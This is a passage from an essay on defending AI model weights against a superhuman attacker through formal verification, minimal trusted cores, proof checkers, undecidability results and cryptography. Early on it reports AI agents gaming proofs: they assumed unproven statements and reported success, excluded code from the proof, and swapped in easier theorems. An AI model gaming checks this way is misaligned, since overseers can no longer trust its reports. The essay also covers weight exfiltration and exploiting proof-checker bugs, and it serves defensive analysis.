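Two later projects went further. One, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), verified xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. Two people gave AI agents 6,058 instructions, and the agents worked for 2,153 hours, about as long as one person works in a year. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, but the computing probably cost more to provide, because the subscriptions were flat-rate and the agents used them heavily. The proofs also cover code in which several tasks run at once, which has long been a weak point of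 verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* had given this weakness as the reason nobody had verified the version of seL4 for several processors.

The other project, *SafeJIT* (2026), is a just-in-time engine, a program that turns other programs into machine code while they run. Browsers use such engines to run the scripts in web pages. In four weeks, AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and proved it correct down to the machine code. The agents wrote the first engine in under two hours, but the first complete version with a proof took about ten working days. AI had made both tasks much less work, but the proof still took most of the time.

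These projects also show that the defender still has to check what was proved. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. Buterin describes an AI that replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. A proof checker rejects false steps however clever the author is, but it can't detect that a statement is weaker than the defender wanted. The defender therefore has to read the final statements and the list of assumptions, which is usually much less work than reading all the code. But writing the right statement can be difficult, and several verified systems have failed because their statements were wrong.

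### What is still too large

Operating systems such as Linux, with about 40 million lines of code, remain far beyond anything that people or AI have verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines the few available measurements and suggests that the labor grows with the square of the amount of code. If a project of L lines took P person-years, one of n lines would take

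P × (n / L)²

Linux is about 4,000 times as large as seL4. Because verification effort grows with the square of program size, Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years, even if verifying something like seL4 now took only 8. For the same reason, working a hundred times faster would allow verification of programs only ten times as large in the same time. The essay predicts that AI will speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. Philipp's results already exceed that speedup for small modules, though mostly with weaker theorems.

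The formula rests mainly on data from seL4, whose parts depend on each other unusually closely. It implies much less work for software made of separate parts. If 10,000 lines of code take 20 person-years to prove, a million lines would take 200,000 person-years as a single interdependent program. As 100 separate components of 10,000 lines each, they would take 2,000 person-years, plus the work of proving that the components fit together. If AI cut the labor by a factor of 40, the 2,000 person-years would become 50.

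A superhuman defender might have enough labor to verify Linux anyway, but it would have little reason to, since it could write a smaller replacement that is easier to verify.

### A small core with everything else outside

Buterin proposes organizing software around this difference. A "secure core" would hold the most important permissions, and developers would use AI to keep it small and verify it thoroughly. Everything else would run in sandboxes outside the core, with only the permissions each program needs. Developers could keep writing those programs quickly and accept some bugs in them. Buterin names operating system kernels and Ethereum as future cores, and hopes hardware will become one too.

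Buterin argues that verification helps most where the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it. For example, an AI could write a very fast program that no human can follow, along with a proof that it always gives the same answers as a slow, readable one. People would then only need to understand the readable version. *evm.asm*, a project Buterin describes, is building part of Ethereum's software this way, but it is still at an early stage, and its developers warn people not to use it for anything of value.

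Restricting permissions reduces the number of flaws useful to an attacker. Suppose B's software has a million lines and 100 undiscovered flaws, spread evenly, each of which would give A control of the program that contains it. If all the software runs as one program with access to the weights, any of the 100 flaws gives A access to them. If only 20,000 lines have permission to read the weights, those lines contain about two of the flaws. The other 98 give A control of components that can't read the weights, so A still has to find a way to reach them. B can then concentrate on verifying the 20,000 lines.

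A component that A controls can still send messages to any other component the policy allows it to contact. B can't cut the weights off completely, because it needs them to produce answers for the outside world. But B could add a gate, a small program that is the only route from the part of the system holding the weights to the network. Klein and colleagues show that seL4 can enforce this kind of arrangement, in which information from one part reaches another only by passing through a third.

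The kernel's theorem doesn't cover what the gate lets through, so the gate needs its own specification and proof. A simple and useful specification would limit the gate to sending 10 kilobytes a second. A would then need more than three years to get a terabyte of weights through it, even if every answer B sent secretly carried pieces of them. The proof would not have to address what the answers mean. As with the slow network link described earlier, A could compress the weights, and a limit this low would also restrict how many people B could serve.

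Everything depends on the core, so a flaw there is like a single flaw that defeats every layer of a layered defense. Concentrating the danger in a small amount of code makes sense if B can prove that code correct, but is reckless otherwise.

B's own model is the hardest part to place. Nobody knows how to write a full specification for what this enormous collection of numbers should do, which suggests keeping it outside the core with few permissions. But a defender with no human staff would need the model to write its software and repair its systems. One solution is to let the model propose changes but not install them. It would submit each new program with a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small verified checker in the core would install the program only if the proof was valid. An attacker who deceived the model could still make it propose harmful software, but the checker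 would reject anything that broke the specification. The model would also need to be unable to change the specification.

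## How do verified systems still get broken?

A security proof depends on a specification that covers the right properties and on a trusted computing base, the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for the claim to hold. The theorem about the 64-byte buffer, for example, doesn't require the program to erase a message after use, so a password could stay in the buffer for A to read later. It assumes that n doesn't change between the check and the copy, which may be false if two programs share the memory. It doesn't cover the unverified program that reads the buffer next. And if the proof checker has a bug, the theorem may be false. Researchers have found real cases of all these problems.

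### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and each had a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers read the code and ran it while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk. They also checked whether known bugs in unverified systems occurred in the verified ones. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules the servers use to coordinate.

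They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request to Verdi |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report success for an incorrect program |

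Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang, so they mainly threatened availability.

One of Chapar's bugs arose because its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. When an old packet arrived a second time, the server applied it again, overwriting newer data. If an administrator gave someone access to a file and later revoked it, an attacker might restore the access by resending the first update, even though every theorem about the algorithm would still be true.

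The researchers exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by deliberately breaking the program. IronFleet's code ignores repeated requests, which are common because clients resend a request when the reply is late. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a banking system, the change could have let a payment go through twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the application could filter out repeats. B could test its own specifications the same way, by breaking its programs one line at a time and looking for changes that still pass verification.

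One bug involved a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. It crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but it ran out of memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

The results are fairly encouraging for defenders, although the study covered only three research prototypes and excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware. The parts with bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs in its linking code, which suggests that extending the proof to more of the surrounding code works.

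### How KRACK got past two proofs

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that then protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Cryptographers had proved WPA2's method of agreeing on keys secure more than a decade earlier. Matthew Green's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) discusses how the attack could have been missed.

When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and then replies. If the reply doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again. An attacker within radio range can force this by blocking the reply. Vanhoef and Piessens explain in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the device then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter.

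The reset matters because WPA2 encrypts each packet with a string of bits, the keystream, which depends on the key and the packet number. If the number repeats, so does the keystream. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the device encrypts messages m₁ and m₂ with the same keystream k, the attacker can combine the two encrypted packets:

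(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess m₁ can work out m₂. Many packets have predictable contents.

The KRACK attack on WPA2 Wi-Fi doesn't contradict the proof that the protocol's key exchange keeps the key secret, because the attacker never learns the key. A separate proof showed that the encryption was secure as long as packet numbers didn't repeat under one key. Nobody had proved that the exchange would never reset those numbers, and KRACK makes it do so. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* points out that both proofs remain valid because neither was meant to cover this behavior.

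Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable. They cleared the key from memory after installing it, as the Wi-Fi standard suggested, so the second time they installed a key made entirely of zeros.

Vendors patched the flaw behind KRACK, but Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger write in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that for years there was no formal argument that the patches worked. Their model was the first detailed enough to detect the attack. They say the analysis was difficult because the specification is more than three thousand pages long and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways. B would face a similar difficulty in proving that its separately verified components are secure together.

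### Flaws in newer verified software

AI agents wrote and verified the file compression program lean-zip in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the same data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break it. A Claude agent, which did not know that the program was verified, ran it almost 106 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

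The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte file could crash lean-zip if the size recorded for its contents was several exabytes, because nobody had verified the code that reads that size. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24. Numbers on a 64-bit machine wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the next read could overflow that space. This is the same kind of mistake as the wrapped length in the buffer example, but every Lean proof about a running program depends on the runtime being correct.

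A dispute over libcrux, Cryspen's partly verified cryptographic library, concerned errors in the proofs themselves. In February 2026 Cryspen wrote that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", then reported three such bugs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later counted 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of those nine was a 32-bit message counter that could wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse numbers that must never repeat, much as KRACK does.

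The other four were in the specifications and proofs. One concerned ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, which shrinks numbers to save space and later expands them. To expand a number x that takes up d bits, it calculates

3329 × x / 2ᵈ

and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and rounding down. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is right for the shrinking step, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gave 832.

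The code that users ran had the correct formula. A proof that it matched the specification should therefore have failed, but the project's settings made the prover accept that part without checking it. For the same reason, the prover accepted a supposed proof that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both parts as verified.

These errors were in the part that Cryspen described as proved, but no machine had checked the proofs. B could avoid that failure by checking every proof each time the code changes. Incorrect specifications are harder to rule out. Cryspen reports two such errors in nine years for HACL*, an older library that it helps maintain. Bugs were more common in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that accompany the library's 135,000 lines generated from verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024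 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

### Cheating the proof checker

If B installs any program that comes with a valid proof, a bug in its proof checker would be extremely valuable to A. Thane Ruthenis raises this problem in the comments on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin, while discussing whether people could make a deal with a hostile superintelligence. The superintelligence might offer tools to enforce the deal, with proofs that they work. Ruthenis expects such tools to be "optimized to exploit bugs in our proof-verifiers", or to exploit flaws in human thinking so that people misunderstand what the tools do.

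The usual reply is that the checker can be very small. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks each step of every proof against fixed rules. Only a bug in the kernel, or in something the kernel relies on, can make it accept a false theorem. Independent checkers, such as nanoda, can also check the same proof.

Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for at least five bugs that could let someone prove a false statement. A proof of one false statement, such as 0 = 1, can be used to prove anything, including that any program meets any specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of the bugs, according to Lean's release notes (2026), and OpenAI's internal models produced exploits for two others.

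In the most striking case, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, on July 25. Lean's kernel and another checker, nanoda, both accepted it. According to Lean, nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Tracing the false proof to the kernel took three days. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented, "This is going to keep happening."

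A second checker therefore adds less protection than it might seem to. An attacker can look for bugs in each checker separately, as with layers of defense that an attacker can beat one at a time, so the second checker might only double the search and add the work of combining both exploits in one proof.

Two checkers can also share a bug. Lean's developers report that nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one of the August bugs, but accepted a false proof that used another of those bugs. They believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. One possible reason checkers share bugs is that nobody has fully written down Lean's rules, a problem that *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes. Someone writing a new checker may therefore have to imitate the kernel, and could copy its errors.

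More checkers are still worth having because they run quickly. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists a checker written from scratch that checks Lean's main library of mathematics in about 37 minutes. Running the same kernel again is much less useful. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a false proof that several versions of the official kernel still accept when they recheck it.

A better defense is to verify the checker. Kumar helped write Candle, a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and lean4lean's developers are working toward such a proof. B would need another tool to check that proof, but it could use several unrelated tools and take its time, since it would only have to do this once if the checker never changed. Finding every flaw is also easiest in a small program that never changes. Lean's kernel is still changing, and age alone doesn't guarantee correctness. Machine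 Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle, the older tool used for seL4's proof.

The proof would also have to cover what the checker runs on. One of the August bugs was in the Lean runtime, not the logic. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and let a proof corrupt the checker's memory. A verified checker running directly on a verified operating system kernel like seL4 would leave A far less to attack, apart from the hardware.

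People might catch a false proof even if the checkers don't. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Lean's recommended checks and fool experts for at least 48 hours within the next year. Both expect AI to find more bugs. Thomas bet against it because Lean lets experts inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually looks odd in at least one of them.

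That gives B little protection unless B runs those inspections automatically before installing anything. Experts examined the Collatz proof because its claim was extraordinary. A false proof that a routine update is safe would not attract that attention, and the update could do its damage long before 48 hours had passed.

Ruthenis's point about misunderstanding also applies to valid proofs. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's standard tools accept the theorem and display it in that form. Any additional checker would accept it too, because 1 × 0 is 0. Display errors can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a text-handling bug outside the kernel.

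Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, addresses altered meanings by comparing the proved statement with one from a trusted file. B should therefore write the statement and all its definitions itself, and accept only the proof from anyone it doesn't trust.

### Control of a machine and harm to the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro disagree with Andrew Dickson about how much a defender can hope to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should build powerful AI and the systems around it to provably meet human requirements. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to spaceflight. If a scientist invents a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, engineers ask for the algorithm as code and verify it instead of letting the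 scientist fly the rocket.

Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Applying it to the world requires an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson thinks neither is likely to be available for the dangers people worry about most, such as an engineered disease. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* similarly distinguishes two gaps that attackers can use. A proof closes the gap between the specification and the program, but not the gap between the world and the specification.

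In the discussion that followed Dickson's essay, Omohundro described a more limited aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The proofs would show that attackers of a specified kind can't do specified things, such as extract a cryptographic key. Omohundro still hopes to extend the proofs to the physical design of hardware, so the two sides still disagree, but they are closer on software than they first appear.

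B can state precisely the requirement that no outsider gains control of the machine. For example, it could require that the machine run only programs that carry the owner's digital signature, whatever messages arrive from the network. This requirement refers only to data inside the computer. A requirement that the machine do no harm would refer to everyone its output might affect, and to prove it, B would need a definition of harm and a model of how people will react to what they read. Dickson's objection seems decisive against any such proof. It is much weaker against the proof about control, where it mostly concerns whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

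Even modest requirements are easy to get wrong, though. Keeping eavesdroppers out of a Wi-Fi network is a narrow goal, yet the method for agreeing on keys was 14 years old before anyone published the KRACK attack on it. A superhuman B should leave out fewer requirements, but it can't prove that its list is complete, and an equally capable A would look for whatever is missing. The signature rule has an obvious gap. If A persuades B's owner to sign a program that sends out the weights, the machine will run it without breaking the specification.

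## Do undecidability results favor attackers or defenders?

The proofs discussed so far are about programs the defender chose. A defender may also want to know whether somebody else's program is malicious, and several theorems show that no method can answer this correctly for every program. This limit matters much less to a defender who can decide which programs to run, but people often take the theorems as bad news for defenders. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, by Bueno, Compton and colleagues, collects examples, including a 2005 magazine article that correctly said "there isn't (and never will be) a general test" for malicious code.

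### Cohen's contradictory virus

In 1983 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, wrote an experimental computer virus in eight hours. In each of five authorized tests on a Unix system, it gave him full control within an hour. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can insert copies of itself, sometimes altered, into other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) and the journal article *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) prove that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses.

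Suppose there were a perfect detector, D, which always finishes and is always right. Anyone could then write this program, which contains a copy of D:

```
if D(this program) = "not a virus":
    infect another program
continue with ordinary work
```

The first line runs D on the program's own code. If the result is "virus", the program skips the second line and infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If the result is "not a virus", the program infects another one, so D is wrong again. Since D is wrong in both cases, it can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to a superintelligent detector as much as to a simple one.

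Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, is more general. If a question is about what a program does, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem covers "Does this program ever send out the weights?" but not "Is this program longer than a thousand lines?", which is about the program's text. Lohn thinks that even an extremely advanced AI is unlikely to overcome this limit.

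In 1988, Leonard Adleman studied virus detection using more abstract mathematics than Cohen had. Bueno and colleagues report that the detection problems Adleman considered are "Π₂-complete", which makes them harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program ever finishes. Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could not solve them.

Cohen's proof uses a different program to defeat each detector, so it doesn't rule out a perfect detector for each known virus. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White described a virus that has no perfect detector. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents this result and Cohen's theorem as the field's two main impossibility results.

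Whenever the virus spreads, it replaces one of its subroutines with new code, which can be anything, including a copy of the defender's detector. The virus spreads only if this subroutine doesn't flag it. If the detector flags the program that contains its copy, that program never spreads, so the detector has flagged a harmless program. If the detector clears the program, it spreads, so the detector has missed a working virus. Even a defender who understands every line of the original virus therefore can't detect all its descendants without error.

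### Finite machines

These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory and time. A real computer with m bits of memory can be in only 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must repeat a state, and from then on it loops forever. A defender could, in principle, run a program until it did something forbidden or repeated a state. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so nobody could finish the test.

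A more practical question is whether a program can do something forbidden within its first t steps. Cohen's trick fails here because, if D needs more than t steps to analyze the contradictory program, that program will still be running its own copy of D at step t. The right answer is then "not within t steps", and the defender can stop the program at that point.

Bueno and colleagues studied this question for programs that unpack hidden code and run it, a common way to get malicious software past a scanner. They proved that with a time limit the problem is decidable but NP-complete. This means a forbidden run is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

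In *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003), Spinellis had reached a similar result for mutating viruses of limited length. His proof uses a virus that carries a counter, a flag and a logical formula with N variables. Each generation tests one combination of true and false values, turns the flag on if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. After 2ᴺ generations the virus has tried every combination.

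A detector that could always tell whether a program is a possible descendant of this virus could also tell whether any combination of variable values makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try.

But Spinellis also describes a detector for the same virus that is fast and accurate enough. It flags every program that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the values of its flag and counter. Its only mistakes are false alarms about versions the virus would never produce, which few users would mind.

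In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp generated viruses that are NP-complete to detect reliably by examining their code. Popular antivirus scanners missed them, but a statistical detector caught them easily. Hardware engineers have also made progress on NP-complete problems. According to Bueno and colleagues, they could check designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s and about 5,000 three decades later.

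Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, therefore recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice. This is sensible advice against ordinary criminals, but a superhuman attacker would study B's detector and write programs it gets wrong, so B needs something better than a detector that is usually right.

### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

Cohen's theorem shows that no detector can accept every harmless program and reject every dangerous one. A defender can still keep out every dangerous program by rejecting everything. Cohen recognized this, and concluded in 1987 that isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe. He also warned that cautious rules tend to move a system gradually toward isolation, because each harmless program or file they block makes the system a little less useful.

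Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, lets a defender reject dangerous programs without rejecting nearly all programs. The defender publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants the defender to run a program must attach a proof that the program obeys it. The defender's computer works out from the program's code what the proof has to establish, then checks each step of the proof. The defender doesn't run the program if the proof is missing or any step is invalid.

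This avoids the undecidable problem of judging every program. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The supplier has the difficult job of finding the proof, but can write the program so that a proof is easy to find. B's rule, described earlier, of installing only programs that come with a valid proof applies Necula's idea.

In any sound proof system, some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless. If they all could, a defender could check any program by searching through all possible proofs while running the program on all possible inputs. The defender would eventually find either a proof that the program is harmless or an input that makes it do harm. That would decide whether any program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

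That loss is probably small, because B needs only one program for each job. If it can't prove one sorting program safe, it can write another. The more serious danger is an incomplete policy. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* mentions earlier work on attacks against proof-carrying code that become possible when the policy omits a condition needed for safe execution.

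### Stopping a program instead of predicting it

B can also run a program it doesn't understand and intervene before the program does something forbidden. Suppose no program may send anything to the network after reading the weights. No algorithm can decide in advance for every program whether it will break this rule, but B can watch a program as it runs and stop it just before it sends the first forbidden message. The seL4 kernel offers similar protection. Its integrity theorem proves that the kernel limits what a component can change, whatever code the component runs.

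Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), worked out which policies different methods can enforce.

| Method | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze the program before running it | Those that a test can decide for every program | The program contains no network instructions |
| Watch the program and stop it | Those whose violations show up at a definite step | The program sends nothing after reading the weights |
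| Rewrite the program before running it | Some policies beyond the reach of the other two methods | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

In the secret file example, a monitor that can only stop programs would have to stop every program that requests a list of files, including those that never use the list. A rewriter can replace each request with one that leaves out the secret file, so the program can carry on.

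Watching a program run works less well for availability. If B's policy is that the program must eventually answer every request, B can never observe a violation, because the answer might still come. B can instead set a deadline of one second and easily detect when the program misses it. But stopping the late program doesn't produce the answer, so B also needs a simple backup program that is certain to finish in time.

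### What attackers can't decide

Rice's theorem applies to attackers too, because whether a program is exploitable depends on what the program does. No attacker, however intelligent, has a method that correctly decides for every program whether it can be exploited.

Undecidability is less of a problem for the attacker than for the defender. An attacker who tries every possible input will eventually find an exploit if one exists, and can confirm it by running it. If none exists, the search may never end, so the attacker can't always know when to give up, but it doesn't need to know this to break a vulnerable program. The defender has no search that is guaranteed to confirm that an arbitrary safe program is safe. However, the defender can choose a program whose safety it can prove, and the attacker has to work with that choice.

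Undecidability affects attackers more directly when their own code has to recognize a target. Ken Thompson described a malicious compiler that recognizes when it is compiling a login program and secretly adds a way in. Cohen's countermeasure is to write a login program so different from the original that the "best AI program of the day" couldn't recognize it in the time the compiler takes to run. No compiler can recognize every possible login program, because whether two programs do the same thing is undecidable in general. But a superhuman attacker's compiler would recognize many more of them than Thompson's could, so this defense is weak unless the defender can keep the login program's design secret or change it often.

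### Exploits as programs

Dullien's theory of exploitation helps explain why it is hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. A programmer has an ideal machine in mind, with a definite set of states and rules for moving between them. The program imitates this machine on a real computer, which has far more possible states. Dullien calls a state "weird" if it corresponds neither to a state of the ideal machine nor to a normal step between two of them.

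A bug or hardware fault can put a computer into a weird state, where the program keeps applying its usual rules to data they were never meant for. Each input the attacker sends then has an unplanned effect, like an instruction for a new computer, called a "weird machine". An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the system's security rules. Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, similarly trace weird machines to the gap between the programmer's model and the program that actually runs.

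Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. When someone sends the right password, the server reveals the secret and deletes both. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes k guesses should have at most a k / 2³² chance of learning another user's secret. Dullien also lets the attacker flip any single bit in the server's main memory, once, at any moment.

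In one version of the server, each record has three cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attack on it works as follows:

1. The attacker stores and retrieves some pairs until one of its own records sits just before the victim's.
2. It flips a bit in the address that leads to its own record, which moves the address forward by one cell. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password, and the first cell of the victim's record, which holds the victim's password, as the address of the next record.
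3. The attacker sends its own secret as a password. The server deletes the misread record and writes a new address into what it treats as the record's last cell. This replaces the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict.
4. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

The server runs only its own code, in an order the code allows, so defenses that stop attackers from diverting a program to other instructions would not have helped.

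The other version keeps its pairs in a plain list of 5,000 slots, with no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that anything an attacker could gain from the flipped bit, the attacker could also gain by making at most about 10,000 extra requests instead. That many guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of hitting the victim's password. Both versions do the same job, so whether the attack is possible here depends only on the choice of data structure.

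Dullien's proof relies on the assumption that the victim stores a secret and never collects it. When someone collects a secret, Dullien's code sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in its slot. An attacker could then flip the last bit of that zero, send 1 as the password, and receive the secret if no new password-secret pair had taken the slot. Erasing the secret as well would prevent this.

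Dullien concludes that complexity helps the attacker and that most flawed programs are exploitable, given enough preparation. Experts have repeatedly been wrong when they declared a flaw harmless, as they did with one in the Apache web server. B should therefore prefer designs that it can prove resistant to corrupted memory, or that detect corruption and shut down. Blocking one known method of attack helps less, because an attacker who finds a way around the block can reuse it.

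### Inputs simple enough to check

If an attacker's inputs can act as a program, deciding whether an input is safe can be as hard as deciding whether a program is safe. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, tries to avoid this problem. *What are Weird Machines?* describes its aim as eliminating broad classes of input-related bugs and the weird machines that come with them. LangSec's main advice is to define exactly which inputs are valid, keep that definition simple enough for a small program to check completely, and reject any other input before the rest of the code processes it.

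For example, B might accept only messages of 1 to 64 letters and digits. A checker can always tell whether a message is valid by reading it once and counting the characters. At the other extreme, B might accept documents that contain scripts. No general method can determine what every script will do, so no checker can correctly separate all the harmful documents from the harmless ones.

Simple formats also make it possible to prove that two programs interpret messages in the same way. For the simplest formats, called regular languages, an algorithm can always decide whether two checkers accept the same messages. For somewhat richer formats, including general context-free languages, the question is undecidable. When two programs disagree about a message, an attacker may be able to use it to make the second program do something harmful after the first has passed it as harmless.

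Cohen had considered a similar restriction. A system whose only function is to display files can't be infected, because nothing a file contains can make it modify anything. He thought this could work for mail systems but not for software development, where people need to run new programs.

A valid message can still contain a harmful request. If the rules allow a one-line request to delete a file, a checker will accept that request from an attacker too, unless B controls who may send it. LangSec makes it easier to prove that B's programs handle messages as intended, but B still has to decide which requests to obey.

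Undecidability thus favors attackers only against a defender that has to accept whatever programs and files they send. It does little harm to a defender that writes its own software, demands proofs from others and keeps its input formats simple. To defend itself this way, B would have to reject useful programs and documents that don't meet its rules. It also couldn't apply the rules fully to its own model, because the model has to interpret ordinary language, and no simple grammar separates sentences that will mislead it from those that won't.

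## Could a superintelligence break the cryptography defenders rely on?

B's rule of running only programs that carry its owner's digital signature is useless if A can forge the signature. B also needs encryption to send anything private over cables that A may be tapping. Even if the code has no bugs and the chips leak no keys, digital signatures and encryption both depend on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved.

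### Why a few more bits matter

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of bits. If A can do no better than guess, a key of k bits leaves it 2ᵏ possibilities, and it has to try half of them on average. Suppose A can test 10¹⁸ keys per second. Finding a 128-bit key then takes

2¹²⁷ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds

or about 5 trillion years. If A builds a computer a million times faster, B can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the key.

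Those bits add little to B's work. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. B therefore does about 40 percent more work for the longer key, while A's search takes 2¹²⁸ times as long. No other defense available to B increases A's work so much relative to B's own. A large quantum computer could cut the search for a 256-bit key to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, but that would still take trillions of years at the same speed.

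AES requires both sides to have the same key already. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key over a tapped line, and lets anyone check a signature that only the owner of a private key can make. The public key contains enough information to work out the private key, so the method is safe only if the calculation is too hard. To break RSA, for example, an attacker would have to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Known methods do this much faster than trial and error, so an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to be as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key.

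### What nobody has proved

All of this is computational security. A has the information it needs to break the protection, and B is betting that A lacks the computing power or a good enough method. This kind of security requires one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse for nearly every input. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, but nobody has proved that any one-way functions exist.

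A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P differs from NP, which was still an open question in late November 2026. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. A can quickly check a guessed key, so if P equaled NP, A could also find the key relatively quickly. One-way functions can therefore exist only if P and NP differ. They might not exist even then, because the hard cases could be rare, and B needs almost every key to be hard to find.

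Russell Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), described five worlds that fit what mathematicians know.

| World | What is true there | What B could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or near enough | Only methods that resist unlimited computing power |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but hard cases are difficult to find | The same |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are common, but one-way functions don't exist | The same |
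| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Encryption with shared keys, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Everything in use today |

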